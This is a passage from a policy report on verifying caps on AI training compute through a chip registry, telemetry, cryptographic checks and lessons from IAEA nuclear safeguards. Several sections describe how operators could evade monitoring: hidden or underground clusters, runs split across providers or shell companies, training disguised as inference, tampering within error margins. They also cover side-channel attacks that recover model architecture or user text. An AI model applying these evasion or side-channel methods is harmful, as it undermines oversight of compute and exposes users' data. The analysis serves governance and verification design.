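Customs records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself, so the registry would also need inspectors or production records at the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten's model would halt production at any factory that nobody can track. China would be unlikely to accept this rule for its own industry unless it also applied to TSMC. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think building a hidden plant for leading AI chips is infeasible, and they expect that any such plant would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

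### Searching for hidden data centres

If the count doesn't add up, the registry or its member states have to look for buildings that might house undeclared clusters. Satellite images are attractive because they don't require permission from the country being photographed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the images work well for finding facilities down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A facility of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs the cooling equipment of a much larger normal building, so it looks unusual from above.

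A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use a lot of power day and night, which distinguishes them from offices and shops but not from cryptocurrency mines, smelters and some hospitals. American officials have identified 137 large cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. Inspectors could use electricity data to list places to visit, but many of those places would have nothing to do with AI.

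These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a cluster. Wasil and colleagues list ways to avoid detection, such as putting the data centre underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water or building it inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searches cannot rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide.

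Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. At 40% utilisation, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 292 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which gives whistleblowers and spies some time to find it. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three days.

### Training across small sites and several providers

An operator can also spread the chips across small sites. Twenty sites with 1,000 H100s each have the same total capacity as the 20,000-chip cluster, but each draws only about a megawatt, so satellites might miss them all. If the sites lost no efficiency by working together, they would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same 146 days. Coordinating over long distances would probably slow them down, but even at half the speed they would finish in under ten months.

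The sites have to exchange model updates. If they are registered, their outside connections may reveal the exchanges, unless these happen too rarely to stand out. If they are unregistered, the registry receives no network readings and has to rely on the chip count. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better methods for low-bandwidth training could also use consumer GPUs, which most tracking proposals exclude.

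A developer without its own data centre could split a run among cloud providers. If it rented 2,000 H100s from each of ten companies, every provider would see only a tenth of the run. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, none would see more than about 10^25, and each could honestly say that it had hosted nothing above the limit.

Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that splitting a training job across providers is detectable. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the argument depends on each provider being able to recognise what its own chips are doing. If ten providers each report a large training job for the same customer, somebody can add the jobs together. But if the customer can pass its training off as inference, the providers won't report any training jobs to add. Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier as a way for providers to recognise training. It suits this case fairly well because the customer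 doesn't control the provider's telemetry.

An international registry would be well placed to add up a developer's computing across providers, since providers don't normally see each other's records. It would need reports on jobs far below the cap, or a developer could avoid being reported by splitting the work among more providers. It would also need to know who the customers really are. Ten shell companies with different names and bank accounts would look like ten customers, unless the registry noticed that their jobs kept starting together and exchanging data.

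### New American rules on chip location and remote access

Some of the records a registry would need may soon exist in the United States. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone to countries such as China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

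The act may not lead to automatic tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a "chip security mechanism". This could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". Eastland's sources said the final text had changed little. Signed location reports from every exported chip would help a registry much more than an occasional inventory that the buyer knows about in advance.

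The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's representatives had told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, that the company could track its chips. This is Foster's account of private conversations, and he said the representatives put nothing in writing. NVIDIA has since promoted Fleet Intelligence for location checks, which makes his account more believable.

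A Commerce Department rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the department's export-control agency, the rule is meant to stop foreign companies from renting American chips in third countries when they could not legally import them. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but 39 days to reach 10^24.

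The rule should produce much better records of who uses the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers are expected to keep evidence of a data centre's customer checks, including whether companies from restricted countries own or control its customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre refuses to provide this information. Suppliers will also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly.

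The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers might therefore stay within the limit. If it then used them all for one training run, American officials would have to discover this before they could argue that it had linked the sites.

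The rule could still change, because the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve affected customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency previously said its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill to expand its powers. Companies could cite that history to challenge the rule in court.

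An international registry would not automatically get these records. Suppliers and the American government will hold them, and the records will contain commercial secrets. They will also mainly concern American technology abroad. Other governments would probably want similar records for clusters inside the United States before relying on them, and neither measure seems designed to collect those.

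## What telemetry discloses about companies, customers and states

An operator that obeys every rule may still object to the registry, because accurate readings from its cluster could help a competitor, an investor or a foreign army. But Rahman and Tajdari, who support telemetry, call their nine counters privacy-preserving because the counters measure physical effects, such as heat and power draw, without access to a model's weights, training data or training settings.

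That is a fair description of what the counters read, but people can infer much more from the readings. Rahman and Tajdari themselves infer whether a chip is training. They also report that WAVE, the much slower profiling system, distinguished kinds of inference with 87–93% accuracy. The basic readings may also reveal a model's size. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya mentions a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, who built an automated inspector from Anthropic's language model Claude. It classified jobs by model size using only power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature.

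Telemetry can reveal private information without recording content, much as a phone bill can show that someone called a cancer clinic without recording what they said.

### Developers and their competitors

Anyone with the one-minute records described earlier could work out the size of a developer's fleet by counting the chip numbers, and its spare capacity from the share of chips idle at the busiest hour. A large training run appears as thousands of chips that start together and stay near full load, so even daily averages show when it began and how long it lasted. If the load on all of them drops sharply in the same minute, the run has probably crashed, and chips that stop reporting may have broken.

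If reported memory use changes overnight on every chip that serves a chatbot, the company may have switched to a model of a different size. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 17.5 gigabytes on each of eight chips. Memory use is an unreliable sign of a new model, though, because the software that serves models often reserves most of the remaining memory in advance.

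Suppose a competitor obtains a month of utilisation data from a developer with 20,000 H100s. For 19 days, 16,000 of the chips run at nearly full load, while the other 4,000 follow a daily cycle. Eleven times, the load on the 16,000 drops sharply and takes two hours to recover. On day 20, the 16,000 all stop. A few hundred then run short jobs for a week, after which 6,000 join the daily cycle.

The competitor could reasonably conclude that the developer finished training a model on day 19, spent a week testing it and then started offering it to customers. The run took about 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, after subtracting the 22 hours lost to crashes. The developer also has 10,000 spare chips, so it could start another run or cut its prices. If the competitor saw the data as it came in, it could launch its own model during the week of testing.

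That conclusion might be wrong. The developer may have abandoned the run, and the 6,000 chips may be serving an old model to a large new customer. But a competitor could still plan a launch or a discount around the conclusion without proof that it is right.

Developers may also doubt that governments would take great care to protect trade secrets. According to Baker and colleagues, past verification methods had to avoid leaks that created serious security risks, but avoiding leaks of trade secrets mattered less. A developer's government might well give up its launch date, which is valuable to the developer, in exchange for a view of a rival state's clusters.

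### Architecture, weights and user text

Finer physical measurements can reveal parts of the model. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) showed that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable contains information about a network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers.

In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, a 2026 conference paper, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered neural network architectures from further away, using the radio emissions of five consumer GPU models at distances of up to 6 metres. They say the method also works through walls. They separated the layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated the layers' settings with 94.0%. A hall with thousands of data-centre chips all emitting at once would probably be a harder target.

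Gargiulo and Kulp cite other studies that recovered weights from physical signals, and two that reconstructed users' text. The attacks that reconstruct text work on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many specialised parts, or "experts". The choice of experts depends on the text, so someone who learns the sequence of choices can work out much of what the user wrote. Kulp coauthored one of these studies.

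The registry's one-minute records are far too coarse to recover users' text from the order in which a model uses its experts. A chip that generates 2,000 tokens per second produces 120,000 in a minute, and a single average does not preserve that order. The privacy claim therefore holds up well for users' text if the registry receives only these records.

Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe, which would make the registry's evidence harder to forge, measures the current in the same kind of cable that Maia and colleagues studied. A registry could limit the probe to 39,000 measurements per second, which was enough to recognise training, but even that rate may reveal something about a model's architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp have published all 1,610 of their recordings, so other researchers could check whether it does. Until someone does so, operators have good reason to insist that raw probe data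 stay in the building.

### Cloud customers

Heim and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers already collect data about their customers for billing, marketing, improving their services and meeting legal duties. They think this data is probably enough to recognise a large training run and estimate its compute. Without the customer's code and data, however, the provider cannot verify which training data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test.

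A registry would give part of this knowledge to a body with which the customer has no contract. Cloud contracts usually promise confidentiality except where the law requires disclosure. A treaty binds states, so each member would probably have to pass a law requiring providers to send the data. Otherwise, providers would have to renegotiate their contracts or ask every customer for consent.

Replacing customers' names with random codes would help only a little. If a drug company is the only customer renting 2,000 GPUs at a site, anyone who knows about the rental can find its records. A competitor that sees the company's usage quadruple in March may guess that a research programme is going well. The job reference makes such guesses easier because it separates the company's work from everyone else's, but without it the registry could not add up the compute that went into one model.

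The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, which includes some telemetry. A chip's temperature is normally not personal data, but a scheduler's record that a named engineer started a job at 2 a.m. is. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations, which would include the registry. The simplest solution is to remove user names before any data leaves the site and let only the provider keep the list that links job codes to accounts.

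Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover only the few customers who develop frontier models, which would spare most companies. But the registry would need a low reporting threshold to catch runs split among several providers, and a lower threshold would cover more ordinary customers.

Customers who object to this disclosure can switch providers. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with less oversight, and that American providers could find it harder to sell to foreign public bodies. A registry with few members would therefore give cloud providers in non-member states a selling point.

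### States and their armed forces

Satellites can already find most large data centres that nobody has tried to hide, so the location of a 100-megawatt site is unlikely to be secret. Telemetry would also reveal how many chips at each site work and how heavily their owner uses them. A table of sites ranked by working chips would help an attacker choose targets for missiles or sabotage. After an attack, the attacker could use the telemetry to see how many chips had stopped reporting and when they came back.

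Activity at a military cluster can be revealing even if nobody knows what the chips are computing. If the load on a defence ministry's inference cluster doubles at midnight, a neighbouring state may suspect that an operation is under way. The ministry could hide such peaks by running meaningless work at quiet times, but that work would waste electricity and count towards any cap on the cluster's total compute.

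States could exempt their military clusters from the registry, but then anyone with access to an exempt cluster could use it for a forbidden run. Cankaya argues that rules without a military exemption would particularly need verification that can withstand a determined adversary. Such rules would also require states to expose the most information.

### China's questions about the H20

China raised similar concerns about American chips in 2025. The H20 is an AI chip that NVIDIA developed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain what the regulator called "backdoor safety risks".

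Tang's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025) reports that China's cyberspace regulator, citing unnamed American AI experts, said NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely shut down chips. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes the three laws the regulator invoked, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentions American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. The Chip Security Act was then before Congress, so the concern about tracking had a public basis.

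NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company's example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip that could have let others tamper with it.

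NVIDIA defended monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. That position would favour a voluntary, read-only registry, but the company has since weakened it by deciding to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States.

NVIDIA's denial did not reassure the Chinese government. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been the only motive.

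A read-only registry would have no shutdown function, which removes the most alarming part of the Chinese complaint. But it would still locate chips, and a government that suspects a hidden function will not accept the manufacturer's word that there is none. China would probably want to inspect the monitoring software and compile it itself, or write its own program to a shared specification.

### The registry as a target

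Each operator already holds its own telemetry, but a thief who stole the registry's copy could compare all the operators. The thief could see which developer had the most spare capacity, which country was building fastest and who was in the middle of a large run. The valuable part would be easy to steal because it is small. Storing one daily average per chip, at two bytes each, would take 20 megabytes a day for 10 million chips, or 7.3 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick.

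Some of the people with access would come from states that want the data. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the verifier is a government working with its own companies to steal the operator's secrets. He suggests that operators could require inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch each other. A registry could apply the same idea to its databases by requiring staff from two rival states to approve any search of another country's records. It could also delete detailed records after a fixed period, although this would limit later investigations.

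The monitoring program is also a security risk, because it runs on every server and a flaw in it could give a hacker a way into thousands of clusters. Those servers hold model weights and customers' data, and stealing these could do much more harm than leaking telemetry. NVIDIA has objected that hardware controls create single points of failure, and the objection applies equally to one program that every operator has to install.

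A data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, would reduce this risk. Cankaya proposes using an optical version, with a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other, to carry a verifier's requests into a secure room. A registry could reverse the direction, so that telemetry left the cluster and no commands came in. Operators would then have to install updates by hand, and the diode would not stop a malicious update that an operator installed. The program should therefore do very little, so that operators can check all of its code.

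### Ways to disclose less

The registry could protect operators by receiving less data, receiving it later or leaving it on site. Each option makes some violations harder to catch.

| Remedy | What it hides | What it costs in verification | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser data | Crashes, short jobs, details of a run | Most signs that distinguish training from inference | Available, since Fleet Intelligence can report once a day |
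| Delayed data | Current activity, unreleased models | Time to stop a forbidden run | Needs no new technology |
| Alerts only | All work that triggers no alert | The chance to notice what the alert rule missed | Researchers have built classifiers, but no tamper-proof version |
| Analysis on site | Everything except an agreed result | Direct access to the evidence | A design, with some working parts |
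| Sealed commitments | Everything that the registry doesn't challenge | Continuous coverage, since the registry checks samples | Hashing is routine, but the devices for AI clusters are a design |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Everything except whether a statement is true | Flexibility, and a great deal of computing | Prototypes for small and medium-sized models |

Coarse data can hide some computation, and how much this matters depends on the cap. If an operator with 20,000 H100s rounds the number of busy chips to the nearest 5% of the total, it can hide up to 500 busy chips. At 40% utilisation, 500 chips would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That hardly matters under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but it is six times a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

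With a delay of 90 days, the competitor in the earlier example would learn about the new model long after its launch. The registry would have 56 days left to act when it saw the start of a 146-day run. It would learn of a 15-day run on 200,000 chips 75 days after the run had ended. Delay is therefore suitable only if the registry aims to punish violations after they happen.

Alerts reveal the least about a cluster's work when they are rare. The pattern of frequent false alarms would be a rough record of that work, so the site would need to combine many readings before sending an alert. It should also send a signed "no alert" message each day so that the registry can distinguish a quiet cluster from a disconnected one. An operator with a copy of the alert software can privately test ways to disguise a workload until one raises no alert.

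Sealed commitments can make it safer to delay disclosure. The operator sends the registry a hash of each day's telemetry, and when the registry asks to see the record months later, it can use the hash to check that the record hasn't been changed. If a record contains only a whole-number utilisation percentage, anyone with the hash can work out the figure by hashing all 101 possible values and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

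### A design in which the data stay on site

Cankaya's design for two rival states combines commitments with on-site analysis. Its network taps, like those described earlier, capture much more than telemetry, including customers' prompts and the model's answers. The verifier again receives only hashes of the traffic, and confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

The check takes place in an isolated room at the data centre, and the room might hold as few as three racks of computers. The operator, the verifier and a third party each own one computer system, and each system comes from a different supply chain.

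The verifier sends its chosen hashes into the room through a one-way link, and the operator supplies the matching data and details of the model, software and hardware used. Each system separately reruns the work and checks whether it broke a rule, for example by training a model or using an unapproved one. The systems then compare conclusions, and if they agree, a minimal result leaves the room and both sides see it.

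The verifier might receive only the hashes it sent in if the check is clean, but might learn which hashes belong to the suspicious data if there is a violation. An operator that cannot produce the data fails the check. If the systems' results differ, no result is released and the two sides investigate.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust completely. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer give these chips the inputs but withhold the output the operator claims, so a compromised chip cannot return the expected answer without doing the calculation.

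Some information still leaks. A verifier's system could deliberately fail, and whether it failed could convey one bit about the data, so the two sides would agree on a maximum number of faults. The number of questions also needs a limit. Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor that Cankaya cites, can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". One answer carries at most two bits, but 10,000 answers could carry 2.5 kilobytes, about a page of text, which could be enough to describe a valuable training method.

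Cankaya expects spies and cheats to be cautious because they want to remain undetected. A state that gets caught once may lose the agreement, so even a modest chance of detection can deter it. This is plausible for a state that benefits from the agreement, but less so for one that expects a decisive lead from a single theft. Software errors also complicate the argument, because they can cause a failed hash and a cheat could blame its violations on them. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, but does not specify the procedure.

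Cankaya's design would collect far more data than a telemetry feed but disclose less. He chose this design because he doubts that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of compute used for training, are enough to catch covert development. The drawback for customers is that a provider that normally deletes conversations after a few weeks would have to keep them, or be able to reproduce them exactly, for as long as the verifier might ask for them. A chatbot that produces a million tokens per second would add about 350 gigabytes of answers a day. The disks would not cost much, but the archive would be a tempting target for attackers and could conflict with data protection rules on how long companies may keep personal data.

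Nobody has built the complete system. The document is a working draft, and experts are invited to find its mistakes. Network taps are ordinary commercial products, and the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to record traffic in Frankfurt. Cankaya has shown that software can exactly reproduce the output of one 4-billion-parameter model. Researchers have built a programmable switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but not the fixed-function version that a treaty would probably need. The cross-checking between rival computers still needs testing by people who try to break it.

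The system's cost is also uncertain. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept the system only if it cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. These figures are targets. The system also needs guards, cameras and inspectors.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets an operator convince the registry that a statement is true, for example that an approved model produced a certain answer, without revealing anything else. Cankaya treats such proofs as a possible replacement for the isolated room, since the verifier's equipment would never handle the confidential data.

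The main obstacle to proving what a cluster has computed is computing time. Cankaya reports that zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one A100, a GPU from 2020, to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Without the proof, the same work takes about half a second at 40% utilisation. Proving everything a cluster does is therefore impractical, but random checks may be feasible. Cankaya estimates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests had broken the rules.

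A model 100 times larger would need 1,000 GPUs for the same assurance, assuming the computation needed for a proof keeps growing as slowly as it did in zkLLM's tests on much smaller models. The estimate covers only inference, so it is little guide to the computation needed to check a cap on training. Standard proof systems also require the operator to publish the model's architecture, which developers may consider a trade secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture of convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images, but that method does not cover large language models.

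A registry that only wanted to check total chip-hours could use a much simpler proof, because proving a sum of whole numbers is far easier than proving that a language model was run. The operator would commit to the number of chip-hours used each day and later prove that they added up to less than the cap, without revealing any day's figure. A competitor who stole the registry's files would therefore not learn when a run began or ended. But the proof would show only that the committed figures total less than the cap, so the registry would still need signed readings to know that the figures came from the chips.

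## Nuclear safeguards: declarations, remote monitoring and inspections

The closest working model for a registry is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system of nuclear safeguards, which checks that civilian nuclear material has not gone into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can count, measure and photograph, but they cannot switch off a reactor. If something looks wrong, they ask the state about it and report what they find.

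### How the IAEA checks a declaration

A state first tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where the material is and how each facility works. States once had to describe a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the agency's Board of Governors changed the rule in 1992 so that states report a facility as soon as they decide to build it. A compute registry would benefit from the same rule, because inspectors could plan where to put meters and cameras before the chips were installed.

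Each facility's operator keeps a running account of the nuclear material that enters and leaves. Typically once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, and inspectors check the result by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. They also compare the facility's records with the state's reports, so a forger has to keep several sets of documents consistent.

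Between visits, seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets inspectors vouch for what happened in their absence. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but doesn't prevent them from opening it. Some power reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors don't open them to count the fuel. They check the paperwork from the last loading, rely on the seal, and look at the fuel when the operator next opens the core. A registry could treat a sealed rack of GPUs similarly.

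The nearest equivalent to telemetry is the unattended instrument, which measures quantities such as radiation, weight or flow around the clock. Some of these instruments send their data to IAEA offices, but not every state permits this, and the agency takes that into account when it plans its work in a country. Inspectors still visit states that allow remote transmission, because an instrument covers only the pipe or doorway where it is installed.

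### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency also estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon if everything else were ready. It uses these estimates to set its timeliness goals, the periods within which it aims to detect that a significant quantity is missing.

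Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235 counts as highly enriched.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
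| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For a registry, the cap would take the place of the significant quantity, and the length of a forbidden run would take the place of the conversion time. Nuclear inspectors already tolerate a gap, shown in the table's first row. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the weapon parts before the next monthly check. Similarly, a two-week run on a large cluster could finish before a registry that relied on monthly reports received the next one.

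### The material balance

To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors use a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a store opens the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, its books should show 110 kg. If stocktaking finds 109.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether a 0.4 kg difference matters depends on the kind of facility. If the material is in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other result. If it is powder, liquid or gas, some difference is normal because measurements are imperfect and material sticks to pipes. The glossary lists an expected uncertainty of 0.2% for an enrichment plant, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a waste store.

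In a plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 8 kg, a full significant quantity. If inspectors set their alarm so that a plant with no missing plutonium triggers it 5% of the time, a loss of 8 kg would trigger it only about one time in four. Inspectors therefore need seals, cameras and more frequent checks in addition to the accounts.

### The same sum for GPU-hours

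Nobody can store an unused GPU-hour for later, so when this equation is applied to GPU-hours, the opening and closing stocks are both zero. The equation then reduces to the subtraction used in compute accounting, which is the hours available minus the hours of declared work and idleness.

A cluster of 20,000 GPUs supplies 14.4 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If the operator can show that 13.5 million went to declared work or stood idle, 0.9 million are unexplained, as much as 1,250 chips provide in a month. At the speed and utilisation used earlier for the H100, that comes to:

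0.9 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is barely 1% of a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but it is more than a cap of 10^24 allows.

Now suppose the registry can verify the 13.5 million hours only to within 3%, or 405,000 hours either way. The unexplained remainder could be anything from 495,000 to 1.305 million GPU-hours, or between 7 × 10^23 and 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Something is probably missing from the declaration, but the registry can no longer say that the missing work was enough to break the lower cap, and it cannot say that all of it belonged to one run.

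The same error would let an operator use 405,000 GPU-hours a month for secret training, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, while its accounts still balanced. The training would pass 10^24 FLOP in the second month. On a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the margin of error would be ten times larger, just as a big reprocessing plant can lose more plutonium within its 1% margin.

Nuclear inspectors detect slow theft by adding up the differences over several periods, and a registry could do the same. After a year, the secret training would total 4.86 million GPU-hours. If the monthly errors were random, they would partly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 1.4 million GPU-hours, so the training would be detectable. But if the errors always ran in the same direction, for instance because the registry had misjudged how many hours a certain job needs, adding up the months wouldn't help.

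Chips are easier to account for than GPU-hours. Like fuel assemblies, they have serial numbers and can be counted individually, so a missing one is an anomaly regardless of measurement error.

The glossary also lists ways in which a state might hide a diversion. Most of them carry over.

| Method | In a nuclear facility | In a GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with monitoring | Interfering with seals or cameras | Replaying old telemetry |
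| Falsifying records | Overstating how much material went to waste | Overstating idle time or failed jobs |
| Using the measurement error | Taking less than the plant's uncertainty | Training within the 3% margin |
| Borrowing | Bringing in material from another site for the inspection | Bringing in chips from another site |
| Substitution | Installing dummy fuel assemblies | Filling racks with broken GPUs |
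| Obstruction | Delaying the inspectors | Delaying them until the run is over |

### Past computation cannot be recounted

Obstruction would work much better against a compute registry than against nuclear safeguards. Inspectors who lose sight of a uranium stockpile for a year can weigh it when they return and work out what is missing. But a GPU that trained a forbidden model in March looks the same in April as one that served a chatbot. The trained weights still exist, but the operator can move or copy the file. After a break in monitoring, a registry would have to rely on records from that period, such as electricity bills or telemetry that the operator had committed to in advance.

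Nuclear work also tends to leave physical traces that inspectors can find by swabbing surfaces, but a swab of a data centre would not show what it had computed. Uranium particles can remain on a wall for years after the work ends. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Western officials suspect traces from undeclared Iranian sites could be evidence of a weapons programme that lasted until 2003.

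The NPT doesn't require China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States to accept IAEA safeguards. All five have made voluntary agreements, but they choose which civilian facilities to offer. The IAEA therefore concludes only that safeguarded material in "selected facilities" in these countries stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow, as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. An AI registry on the same terms would let the United States and China decide which of their clusters could be monitored.

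### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq and found its declared material in order. After the Gulf War that year, they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large undeclared enrichment programme, partly at the same site as its declared reactors. Iraq's accounts had been correct but incomplete, and inspectors had few rights to look beyond what it had declared.

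In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which aimed to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The measures that needed new legal powers became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol tells the IAEA about things that ordinary accounts omit, such as uranium mines, research without nuclear material and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Under an arrangement called managed access, the state may restrict what inspectors see to protect secrets, as long as they can still answer their question.

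The Additional Protocol is voluntary, but the IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only where the protocol is in force.

A registry that received telemetry only from declared clusters would be limited in the same way as the IAEA before 1991, which in practice inspected only declared sites. A registry's equivalent of the IAEA's Additional Protocol would cover chip factories, imports and new data centres, and would let inspectors visit an undeclared building with a day's notice.

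### Remote enrichment monitoring in Iran

The IAEA's best-known use of continuous instruments began with the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. The deal limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67% uranium-235, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. The UN Security Council asked the IAEA to verify Iran's commitments and to report at any time if it had reasonable grounds for concern (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

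From 2016, an online enrichment monitor measured the uranium gas flowing through pipes at the Natanz enrichment plant. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector outside the pipe can estimate how much uranium-235 is inside. Pressure and temperature sensors measure the total amount of gas, and dividing the amount of uranium-235 by that total gives the enrichment level. Inspectors had previously taken gas samples and waited for laboratory results.

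The enrichment monitor measured almost exactly what the deal limited, without revealing how the centrifuges worked. GPU telemetry can't measure training compute as directly. The monitor is therefore a better precedent for a cap on cluster size, which an inventory measures directly, than for a cap on training compute.

The IAEA owns many of its instruments but shares others with operators, who may not want two sets of sensors in a radioactive area. When it shares an instrument, it has to authenticate the data, which means making sure that the readings come from the right sensor and that nobody has changed them. Inspectors can enclose the sensor and its cables in housings that show tampering, sign the data close to the sensor, and split the signal so that the IAEA's copy never passes through the operator's computer. They can also test the instrument with their own reference material. Most of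 these methods would work for a data centre's power meters, but they are harder to apply to counters inside a GPU, where nobody can put a seal between the sensor and the operator's hardware.

The standard safeguards agreement includes confidentiality rules. The IAEA may ask only for the information it needs and must protect commercial secrets. It may share details only with staff who need them for their work and, where necessary, with the Board. A state can keep particularly sensitive designs on its own premises and have inspectors study them there. It can also reject individual inspectors.

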